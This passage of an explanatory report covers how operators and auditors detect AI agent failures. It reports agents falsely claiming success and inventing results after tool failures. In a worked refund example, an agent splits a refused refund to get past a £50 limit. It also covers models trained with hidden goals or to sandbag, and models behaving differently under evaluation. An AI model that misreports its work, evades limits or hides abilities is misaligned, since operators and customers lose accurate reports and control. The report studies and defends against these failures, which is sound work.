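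An operator would rather know how often a claim of success is false. By Advani's counts, the AppWorld agents reported success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of these reports (71 percent) were false. On tau2-bench, the share would be about 7 percent if every successful run also ended with a claim of success. False success also occurs outside software: in *From Language to Action*, a 2026 study of models that control a simulated robot, every model that failed any trials mistook some of its failures for successes.

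### What the judges relied on

Operators often ask a language-model judge to read the transcript and decide whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five judges with several prompts on tau2-bench. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached an AUROC of 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones. A simple text classifier reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It counts words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to rarer ones, and learns from labelled runs which of them accompany false success.

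Confident language inflated the judges' ratings. Three of the judges rated failed runs with a confident ending 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than failed runs in which the agent admitted failure. But confident endings explain only part of the judges' error, since removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. With the official task description, including the list of expected actions, Sonnet scored 0.63. On AppWorld, the judges saw only the names of the agent's calls and tended to treat a long series of calls as a completed task.

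Some of Advani's comparisons make the judges look worse than they are. The best judge scored 0.54 on AppWorld, compared with 0.95 for a classifier, but the test set contained only failed runs, so a judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time would have scored 0.5. Advani also reports that when each method flags 10 percent of tau2-bench runs for review, the classifier catches 72 percent of false successes and the best judge 13 percent. The published precision figures (50 percent for the classifier and 58 percent for the judge) imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the classifier's test data but about 45 percent of the judge's. At 45 percent, even a perfect judge could catch only 22 percent of the false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs.

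The AUROC gap on tau2-bench doesn't depend on these shares, so it is better evidence. But the classifier had an advantage there because it had trained on the same benchmark. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The classifier carries over well to new models but poorly to new kinds of task. It averaged an AUROC of 0.91 on a model family it hadn't seen. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, depending on the version. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest version to between 0.79 and 0.83. If 7 percent of the phone company's success messages were false, the company would have to check about 700 of them against the billing system to find 50 false ones. A company that can automate that check can run it on every refund and has little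 need for the classifier.

### What agents do when a tool fails

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied how agents invent results when their tools break. The study gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server. In each run, software made one chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Some faults cleared up on half of the retries and others were permanent, but every task had another route to the answer. The study then compared each final answer with the true one.

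Over 2,100 such runs, the agents recovered and gave the right answer in 19 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the model. They confidently stated a wrong or unsupported answer in 6 to 26 percent. DeepSeek-V4 was best on both counts. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often (63 percent) but invented more than three times as many answers (19 percent of runs). The kind of fault mattered more than the model:

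| Fault | Correct | Invented | Admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Corrupted output | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Database locked | 55% | 6% | 39% |

In one run, the agent received only half of a file's rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The researchers call this silent ingestion, because the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. In 91 percent of the runs where a tool returned truncated or corrupted data, the agent repeated the call at most once. The table probably understates the danger of truncation, because in 84 of the 307 runs with that fault, the tool's output was of a kind that truncation couldn't alter.

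Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error had appeared, it reviewed every further step and could send the agent a correction. Before the agent submitted its answer, the following checks ran:

1. For totals, averages and counts, code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved.
2. For other answers, code looks for the stated values in the tool outputs and objects if it finds none of them.
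3. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate it.
4. The monitor model checks only whether the answer addresses the question.

The agent could revise its answer once after an objection. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and fabrications fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. The monitor added 6.4 model calls per run to the agent's own 11 steps. But on truncated data, fabrications fell only from 38 to 32 percent. The monitor activated only after a visible error, and truncated data look normal, so it never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. The code couldn't detect the truncation either, because a total calculated from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received.

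### Whether a second model helps

At first sight, the two studies disagree. Advani recommends against relying on model judges, while Kaynar and colleagues report a clear gain from a second model. But they tested different things:

| | Advani | Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mostly changing bookings and orders | Finding and calculating figures |
| Information | The finished transcript, sometimes with the expected actions | The run in progress, with code checks against tool outputs |
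| Role of the second model | Scores the run | Can send the agent back to try again |
| Measure | AUROC for false against real success | Share of correct and invented answers |
| Result | 0.64 at best | Correct answers up 10.7 points, inventions down 6.5 |

The results agree where the tests overlap. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor asked the model whether the answer was invented. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 blocked wrong answers and 39 blocked correct ones. The later version used code to make that check, and most of the gain in correct answers remained even without the model's final check. Some of the gain may come just from trying again. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports that only rerunning the last part of a failed run fixed 16 percent of failures, while telling the agent which check it had failed fixed 45 percent.

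Other studies suggest that judges do well when they can see the evidence. Dubey's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55 percent of failures with 5 percent false alarms. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had strayed from its task, but only 18 percent of cases in which the agent had read corrupted data. In *OpenComputer* (2026), code that read the final state of the software agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a judge that read the agent's log and screenshots agreed on 95. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the agent did not use, because a judge that relies on the same outdated record as the agent will make the same mistake.

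### A checking procedure

For its refund agent, the phone company could proceed as follows:

1. It checks the end state directly. After each run, a separate program looks in the payment ledger for the refund, the amount and any change nobody asked for. The program needs its own read access, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that operators may lack outside a benchmark. Rigid code can also reject good work. In *Agent World Model* (2026), which used such verdicts to train agents, database comparisons combined with a judge worked better than either alone.
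2. It requires evidence for each claim. The agent has to attach the number of the tool call behind every statement, and code compares the two. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, found fewer unsupported claims after tool failures under a policy of this kind, which they call an evidence contract. Dubey's code recalculated totals and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. It caught 96 percent of failures, with no false alarms in 63 good runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5 percent. On 120 later runs it caught 93 percent, but the tasks were simple enough for someone to list the required calls in advance.
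3. It returns tool errors in a form that nobody can mistake for data. A lookup that finds one of two records should return "incomplete: 1 of 2", not just the one record. When Kaynar and colleagues replaced partial data with an explicit refusal at the same point in the task, inventions fell from 35 to 16 percent.
4. It has people read a random sample of full transcripts, including runs that passed every other check, because only the transcript shows how the agent reached its result. If 8 percent of successful runs break a rule, a sample of 30 will contain at least one of them 92 percent of the time. Summaries won't do. Sheshanarayana (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, found that judges changed up to about 31 percent of their verdicts on the same runs when combined tools or delegated subtasks hid some of the steps.
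5. It sends disagreements to a person. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a final verifier rejected 61 percent of the invalid runs on shop tasks but also 17 percent of the correct ones. On airline tasks it rejected 41 percent of the correct ones. A company that automatically reversed every rejected refund would therefore take money back from customers who were entitled to it.

Instructions to the agent can support the third step but not replace it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, and that the rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut the rate about tenfold. Kaynar and colleagues' honesty prompt did less. It lowered inventions from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall but did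 not lower them on truncated data, where an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

### A refund from log to verdict

Suppose a customer complains about two roaming charges and says the phone never left Britain. The company refunds such charges only if its network records confirm this, and refunds above £50 need a supervisor. The log shows five calls:

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the bill | Roaming charges of £40 on 3 May and £25 on 9 May |
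| 2 | Look up the phone's location on both dates | 3 May: Britain |
| 3 | Refund £65 | Refused: above £50, needs a supervisor |
| 4 | Refund £40 | Accepted, reference R1 |
| 5 | Refund £25 | No reply within 30 seconds |

The agent then tells the customer that the phone was in Britain on both dates and that it has refunded both charges, £65 in total. The checking program splits this message into claims and looks up each one:

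| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| £40 refunded | The ledger contains R1 for £40 | True |
| £25 refunded | Step 5 timed out, and the ledger has no entry | False success |
| In Britain on 3 May | Step 2 | True |
| In Britain on 9 May | Step 2 returned nothing for this date | Invented result |

The message and the ledger differ by £25, so the case goes to a member of staff. She first checks the ledger again, because a payment can go through even if the reply never arrives, and an immediate retry could pay the customer twice. The network records show that the phone was in Spain on 9 May, so the company doesn't owe the £25, but it should send the customer a correction.

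She also notices in the transcript that the agent split the refund after the system had refused the full amount. The ledger comparison exposed this forbidden shortcut only because step 5 happened to fail. If it had succeeded, the ledger would have shown £65, as the agent reported. The company can prevent this by applying the £50 limit to each customer's total instead of to each payment. It should also change the location tool so that it reports "1 of 2 dates found".

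### Warnings before the run ends

All these checks come after the agent has acted, although the company would prefer to stop a wrong refund before it leaves the account. Several research groups have therefore built monitors that estimate during a run whether it will fail. These use signals such as repeated actions, error messages and inconsistent decisions. The table gives the share of failures they caught and the share of good runs in which they raised an alarm:

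| Monitor | Agents | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Web agents | 31–32% | up to 10% |
| Same, with a lower threshold | Web agents | about 44% | up to 20% |
| Huang and colleagues | Four benchmarks | 56–93% | 7–13%, with a target of 10% |
| Dubey | Small research agents | 54% | 17% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Pan and colleagues counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came at or after the first mistake that the agent never corrected, while Huang and colleagues counted any alarm before the end of the run. Pan and colleagues also used the test results to choose the best threshold for each false-alarm limit, so an operator should expect somewhat worse results.

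A detector can catch most failures and still leave little time to act. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a simple anomaly detector caught every failure on three of the four benchmarks, but on average only 4 to 8 percent of the run was left. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows that AUROC hides this problem. The study looked at language models that get stuck repeating themselves until they reach the length limit. A rule that flagged only responses at the limit had an almost perfect AUROC, even though it could never give a warning in time.

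Early alarms are difficult partly because failing runs often look normal at first. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn of failed conversations and agent runs was to the failure. Only 5 to 11 percent of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59 to 84 percent of the way through. The paper's small monitor costs less than a thousandth as much per decision as asking GPT-5.2 at every turn, so an operator can afford to run it continuously.

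Monitors of this kind may also need recalibration when the model changes. Dubey calibrated one on runs by one small model and applied it to another doing the same tasks. The monitor raised an alarm on 75 percent of the good runs and was no better than chance at ranking failed runs above good ones. After recalibration on the new model's runs, its AUROC was 0.89. If the phone company's provider replaces the model, a sudden rise in alarms may therefore only mean that the monitor needs recalibration.

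Even a well-calibrated monitor mostly interrupts good runs. If the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and fails on 50, a monitor that catches 32 percent of failures with 10 percent false alarms will flag 16 bad runs and 95 good ones. Cancelling all 111 would annoy many customers for little benefit. The company could instead hold the flagged payments while code checks the claims, which would delay the 95 good runs by a few seconds.

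## Testing whether an audit would find a known failure

Suppose an outside auditor examines the hospital's risk score for a month and reports no faults. The report would be the same whether the score is sound or the audit could not detect what is wrong with it.

How much the report should reassure the hospital depends on the audit's sensitivity, *s*. Suppose one in five such systems has a serious fault, and the auditor wrongly fails 5 percent of the sound ones. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is

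0.2 × (1 − *s*) / [0.2 × (1 − *s*) + 0.8 × 0.95]

At a sensitivity of 85 percent, this is about 4 percent. At a sensitivity of 30 percent, it is 16 percent, so the hospital has learned very little from the audit. The hospital can't work out the sensitivity from an ordinary audit, because nobody knows how many faults the audit missed. It can measure the sensitivity by planting known faults, called seeded faults.

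### Planting the faults

1. Someone outside the audit team copies the system with its data and logs, so that no patient gets a score from a faulty model.
2. This person plants faults of several kinds and sizes in some copies and leaves other copies clean.
3. The person writes down what counts as finding each fault and deposits a hash of the list with a third party, so that nobody can change the list later.
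4. The auditors work with their usual tools and time. They don't know how many faults there are or which copies are clean. If they knew the number, they would keep searching until they reached it.
5. The person compares the findings with the list and counts hits by kind and size, as well as false alarms on clean copies.

For the risk score, the faults could look like this:

| Fault | Small version | Large version |
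|---|---|---|
| Scales report pounds instead of kilograms | One ward | All wards |
| Laboratory results go to the next patient in the table | 2% of records | All records |
| Stated risks are too low | By a tenth | By half |
| The log lacks entries | 1 in 40 | 1 in 4 |
| Test data include scores from after the doctor's transfer request | 5% of cases | Half of cases |

Planting each version twice gives 20 faults. If the faults don't mask each other, the hospital can put two in each of ten copies and leave ten more copies clean.

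A test of auditors needs to include fault-free copies, because otherwise an auditor who called everything faulty would get a perfect result. *HWRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can understand and audit computer hardware they did not design, therefore includes a correct design. On one task, the agents that failed were mostly too lenient. Of 29 failed audit runs, 26 missed at least one of ten hidden faults, while four rejected the correct design.

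Some audits end without a verdict, for instance because a file won't open. *EnvOS* (2026), a method for auditing agents that operate computers, counts such cases separately from faults caught, faults missed and sound cases wrongly rejected. Leaving them out of the total can make the detection rate look higher. If auditors catch 12 of 20 planted faults, miss three and reach no verdict on five, they have caught 80 percent of the faults they judged but only 60 percent of all those planted.

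The person who plants the faults shouldn't be the one who built the audit, because people tend to plant what they already know how to find. In *EnvOS*, the researchers constructed many of the faults after seeing their own checking software, so they treat the results as a diagnosis of specific weaknesses and not as an unbiased detection rate. In a later round, they had a different AI model design the cases and write the program that generated them, though they don't consider this equal to a test by an independent team.

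### What 17 out of 20 means

If the auditors find 17 of the 20 faults, the measured sensitivity is 85 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 62 to 97 percent. If the true sensitivity were 62 percent, auditors would find 17 or more faults only about one time in 40, and if it were 97 percent, they would find 17 or fewer about as rarely. In the earlier example, the chance of a fault after a clean report could therefore be anywhere from under 1 percent to 9 percent. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would require testing with about 200 faults.

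The total can also hide a weakness in finding small faults. Suppose the auditors found all ten large faults and seven of the ten small ones. The interval is 69 to 100 percent for large faults and 35 to 93 percent for small ones. Even these intervals are too narrow if an auditor who finds one copy of a fault always finds the other, since the test then contains ten distinct faults instead of 20. The sample of clean copies is also small, so even if the auditors raise no false alarm on ten of them, their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

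AI auditors make larger tests affordable, but the operator should run each test more than once because a model's answers can change between identical runs. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a study of automatic detectors of agent behaviour, reports that identical reruns at the lowest randomness setting changed whether one model's answer was correct on 8 percent of its questions.

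Agreement between AI auditors does not show that they can detect a failure. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had models from three companies audit 40 runs by AI agents for cheating, and none of the 120 verdicts flagged a run. This makes it less likely that one auditor was favouring models from its own company, but three auditors that could not recognise cheating would also have agreed. In a more useful check, the auditors reviewed five earlier runs known to contain cheating. The paper concludes that all three reliably detect the obvious forms, but even five catches out of five would be compatible with a sensitivity of 48 percent.

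### What two reviewers both missed

An auditor can also estimate the number of undiscovered faults without planting any, by having two reviewers examine the same system independently. If the first finds 30 faults and the second finds 24, with 18 on both lists, they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different faults.

The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30 faults, or 60 percent. If that reviewer also finds 60 percent of all faults, the 24 findings must be 60 percent of the total:

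total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Four faults probably remain, but the estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and a total of 45 faults would also be plausible. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The calculation assumes that a fault the first reviewer misses is no harder for the second to find than any other fault. In practice, some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose a system has 30 easy faults, which each reviewer finds 90 percent of the time, and 30 hard ones, which each finds 10 percent of the time. Each reviewer will find about 30 faults, about 25 of them in common. The formula therefore estimates about 37 faults in total, although there are 60. Together the reviewers have found about 35, so they will believe they have missed one or two faults when they have missed about 25.

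*HWRE-Bench* contains a real example of separate runs missing the same defects. In a task where agents had to repair a design, ten runs were imperfect, and all ten missed one or both of the same two defects and no others. If two reviewers miss the same defect and find everything else, their lists will be identical, and the formula will estimate that no defects remain.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on the data and the other on the code, their lists will overlap little. Seeded faults can help distinguish these cases. Suppose two reviewers examine the hospital's 20 seeded faults, and one misses five and the other four. If their misses were independent, about one fault would be missed by both. If both miss the same four, they share a blind spot, and the hospital should treat the estimate as a minimum.

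### Audits of models with planted problems

AI developers have begun to test whether audits of language models find known failures. In an early experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting errors in how its training scored answers. Teams who didn't know the goal then tried to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. With so few teams, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 percent. The same people can't repeat the test once they know the goal.

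Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which produced 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and set of auditing tools.

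| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plus records of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Plus altering internal signals to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Plus many prompts that force the first words of the reply | 51.6% |
| Plus many prompts that make the model write the user's part | 53.2% |
| Plus many prompts that make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

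In the last three rows, an additional model wrote the prompts. When the auditor had to use the same techniques without this help, it did no better than with conversation alone, and it never used the plain-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the auditor, which asked about a third as many questions of its own after reading the records of earlier conversations. Trying to make models more honest led them to admit faults they didn't have. Even good evidence didn't always help. The records correctly showed one model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the auditor interpreted this as flattery.

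Success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51 percent for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22 percent for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against admitting the behaviour. The best tool overall succeeded 87 percent of the time on the easiest group, but on the hardest group no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. A developer who tested its audit only on the easiest group would have greatly overestimated how well the audit worked. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the auditor would report a problem in a sound model.

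*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell sound models from ones that were sandbagging, meaning that they hid an ability during a test. One team prepared three sound models and two that sandbagged on certain tests, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits. After 160 person-hours, a second team had classified only one model correctly, having missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three sound ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing all of them. The researchers acknowledge that one team and so few models can't give a reliable error rate. False accusations would still be a serious problem in practice, because a developer who gets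 many of them will probably stop acting on the audit's findings.

### How closely planted problems resemble real ones

Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small part of a model's internal signals in a way other researchers have been able to interpret. A problem that emerges gradually in ordinary training may leave a less distinct trace.

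Planted failures may also be harder to find than natural ones. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the first team had trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to plan this in their written reasoning, where an auditor might have read it. The same models may have been unusually easy to restore to full performance by training, so planted failures in a single experiment can be harder to find in one way and easier in another.

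Practical choices also affect how hard the test errors are to find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test of whether AI auditors help researchers find errors in a paper that an AI agent wrote. A language model identified 25 possible errors per paper and graded them as easy, medium or hard to find. The study then excluded errors that readers could hardly have found in the time available, such as small changes to a number within its margin of error. This makes sense for comparing readers with and without an AI auditor, but sensitivity measured on the remaining errors would overestimate sensitivity to errors in general.

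An operator can avoid some of this artificiality by reusing real failures. The hospital could restore the data from a day when a laboratory feed broke and see whether the auditors notice. But an operator can only reuse failures that someone has already noticed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) scored an automated auditor on whether it recovered 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks. The benchmark's creators had confirmed that all 12 were real. However, the defects were first found through auditing, so a defect that every audit missed could not lower the score. Combining old failures with new ones planted by an outsider gives a more balanced test.

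### When the test rejects right answers

An audit can also fail because its scoring is wrong. SWE-bench measures how well models do programming tasks from open-source projects. A model gets a description of a problem and has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then used to compare their models.

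OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned.
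- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for additional features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three.
- The other seven had various faults.

A model that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6 percent. The best published score was 80.9 percent, so there was little room left for real progress. But models could still gain points on the flawed tasks if they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter, recalled from the software's release notes, that the tests required but the task description did not.

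OpenAI's choice of tasks made this audit good at finding tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lax accept wrong solutions, so models seldom fail them, and the tasks with such tests would mostly be among the 362 that OpenAI left out. Lax tests are more dangerous for an operator because they let a bad model pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and the company has withdrawn its recommendation. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, then judged 200 of these to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. The two reviews differed most on lax tests, which were the fault chosen most often by the engineers for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's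 tasks and by the agents for 4.1 percent.

These two reviews weren't independent, because both started from the same 286 tasks. Their lists must share between 163 and 200 tasks, so the formula above would give a total of 249 to 306 broken tasks, but it can't account for faults among the other 445. OpenAI could check a random sample of those. If engineers reviewed 60 and found none broken, probably no more than about 5 percent of the 445, or 22 tasks, would be broken.

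An AI agent may also pass a test by finding the answer instead of working it out. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, measured this by planting either a correct or a wrong answer in the sources available to agents, in otherwise matched tests. In a basic version of the test, agents scored 19 to 26 percentage points higher when the planted answer was correct, so many successes depended on finding it.

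Evaluators must then decide how to score a run in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its success rate is 80 percent if cheating counts as success, 50 percent if it counts as failure, and 71 percent if the evaluator excludes the runs in which it cheated. An audit report should preferably give all three figures, and if it gives only one, it should state the scoring rule.

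The phone company can apply these findings to its private test set. Staff should review the questions that every version of the chatbot fails, because the expected answer may be wrong. They should also review a random sample of the questions that every version passes.

### What the auditor needs to see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access: black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box. The table adds logs:

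| Access | What the auditor can do | Failure this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Send test cases and compare the answers | Patients on one ward get scores that are too low |
| Some internal values (grey-box) | Use the probabilities behind an answer | The model nearly gave a dangerous answer |
| Weights (white-box) | Search systematically for inputs that cause errors, retrain the model, examine its internal signals | Training has hidden a harmful ability without removing it |
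| Logs | Reconstruct a decision | A laboratory value was missing at 3 a.m. |
| Staff, documents and training data (outside-the-box) | Trace a fault to a choice during development | The provider defined sepsis by billing codes |

*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) uses an example to show how these kinds of access complement each other. A fictional insurance company uses AI to set premiums, and customers complain. The auditor submits test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town get higher quotes. The outputs show the unfair pattern but not its cause. With access to the company's systems and development practices, the auditor discovers that the model relies on old accident data from a time when many young drivers lived in those areas.

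Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a model's outputs. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so testing can prove that a failure exists but can't rule it out. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. For example, test conversations can show that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal signals is stronger evidence that it doesn't than finding no difference in test conversations.

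*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends audits of outputs as a necessary minimum. These audits test the actual system, work for any type of model, are easy to repeat, and carry fewer of the risks of deeper access. This position is compatible with support for deeper access, since an audit can start with outputs and go further where the stakes justify it.

Later experiments suggest that deeper access helps less than Casper and colleagues hoped, at least with current tools. In *AuditBench*, the best tools worked with the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that examined or altered its internal signals helped with the easiest group of models, but lowered the success rate by about 4 points in the groups trained more strongly not to admit their hidden behaviors. *AuditBench* did not test access to documents and data, so its results don't weaken the case for providing them. For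 example, a hospital that had known how Epic defined sepsis could have questioned Epic's accuracy figures before using the model.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies object that auditors could leak their models or trade secrets. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than inspecting its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously and suggest three kinds of protection.

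Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. The developer could give them a mock version of the model to prepare their tests on. Some results would still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the developer needs a way to contest particular requests. Alternatively, auditors could work on the developer's premises, as inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules could also impose penalties for leaks, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that the developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

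*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says a secure environment should also prevent the company from watching the tests, because the company could use what it saw to prepare for the next audit. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried technology that protects both the company and the auditor, but only on small systems that weren't in use.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for the developers of the most capable models. Their cost estimates are very uncertain:

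| Level | Duration | Cost | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice |
| Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Careless work, selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample |
| High | Years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
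| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. The detection columns give expectations based on access, time and methods, not measured sensitivities. Seeded faults could test some of these expectations. For example, a company could hide one unfavourable result among 50 internal tests and see whether a moderate-level audit finds it.

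### Checking that the audited system is the one in use

An audit is useful only if it examines the version in use. The hospital's auditor can hash the audited model file and its settings and compare the result with the hash on the live server. The auditor can also draw 300 inputs at random from the log, run them through the audited copy and compare the scores. If all 300 match, less than about 1 percent of the logged scores differ from the audited version's, provided that the log is genuine. For language models, auditors have to use statistical identity tests instead. Brundage and colleagues include such tests from the moderate level upwards.

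Auditors should also send some requests through ordinary customer accounts, so that the company can't treat audit requests differently. Some models can detect when they are being evaluated and, as Rao and colleagues point out, may behave differently in normal use. This is another reason to include real cases from the logs in an audit.

The audited system matches the live one only until the next change. Brundage and colleagues want each audit result to list the model version, safety settings and deployment method it applies to, and to expire when any of these changes significantly. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as significant. A company that updates its system prompt every week can't repeat a month-long audit each time, but it could rerun the automated parts.

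### Who pays the auditor

Audited companies often choose and pay their auditors. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Auditors of AI developers also need access to the next model, which the company can refuse. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits will become a formality, as they believe happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they know these pressures well, but they also have an interest in more audits.

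The paper recommends that auditors avoid depending on any single client, disclose their terms, and wait before moving between an auditing firm and a company it has audited. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry could pay for audits instead. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want accurate audits. But there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and the paper doesn't recommend a particular one.

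They also want auditors to keep audits separate from consulting. In Farley and Lansang's insurance example, the auditor designs the remedy for the unfair premiums, and later audits check whether the company complies. If the same firm does both, it checks its own work. Farley and Lansang want professional standards and government oversight of auditors, and Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

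An oversight body could compare auditing firms by giving several of them the same system with the same hidden, planted faults, then publishing how many faults each firm found and how many false alarms it raised. The test would have to look like an ordinary contract, because the firms would try harder if they recognised it. A hospital choosing an auditor could then compare these results as well as price.

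## Getting an alarm to someone who can act on it

Whoever receives an alarm needs the authority to act, the time to do it and enough information to decide. Suppose the hospital's monitor detects at 2 a.m. on a Saturday that laboratory results are going to the wrong patients. It emails the data scientist, who reads the message on Monday. The monitor worked, but the wards used wrong scores for two days. Sending the alarm to a night nurse who wasn't allowed to switch the score off, or to an IT manager with 60 other alarms to look at, wouldn't have helped either. A message containing only the words "drift detected" would also have been useless.

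Many organisations haven't settled who should act on an alarm. In workshops described by Rao and colleagues, one expert said it was unclear what the plan is once someone has detected an anomaly.

### Who answers, and by when

Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose three alarm levels. Yellow means investigate, orange means recalibrate the model, and red means return to the previous version. A person first assesses the cause and the effect on patients, and the team records its decision. Al-Horani and Tadesse suggest a review when AUROC falls by more than 5 percent or the calibration slope moves by more than 20 percent, among other limits.

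No trial has tested this proposal, but the four clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed give some idea of how the two limits would work. None would have crossed either limit in its first six months of use. Later, System A would have crossed only the slope limit, System D only the AUROC limit, System B both, and System C neither. A hospital that wants earlier warnings needs stricter limits, which will also produce more false alarms.

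The level should depend on the possible harm as well as on the size of a statistic. The hospital's rules might look like this:

| Level | Example | First recipient | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Missing inputs double on one ward | Data scientist | One working day | Deputy, then the IT lead |
| Orange | Fewer than 60% of transfers had an early alert | Head of the rapid response team | One day | Deputy, then the medical director |
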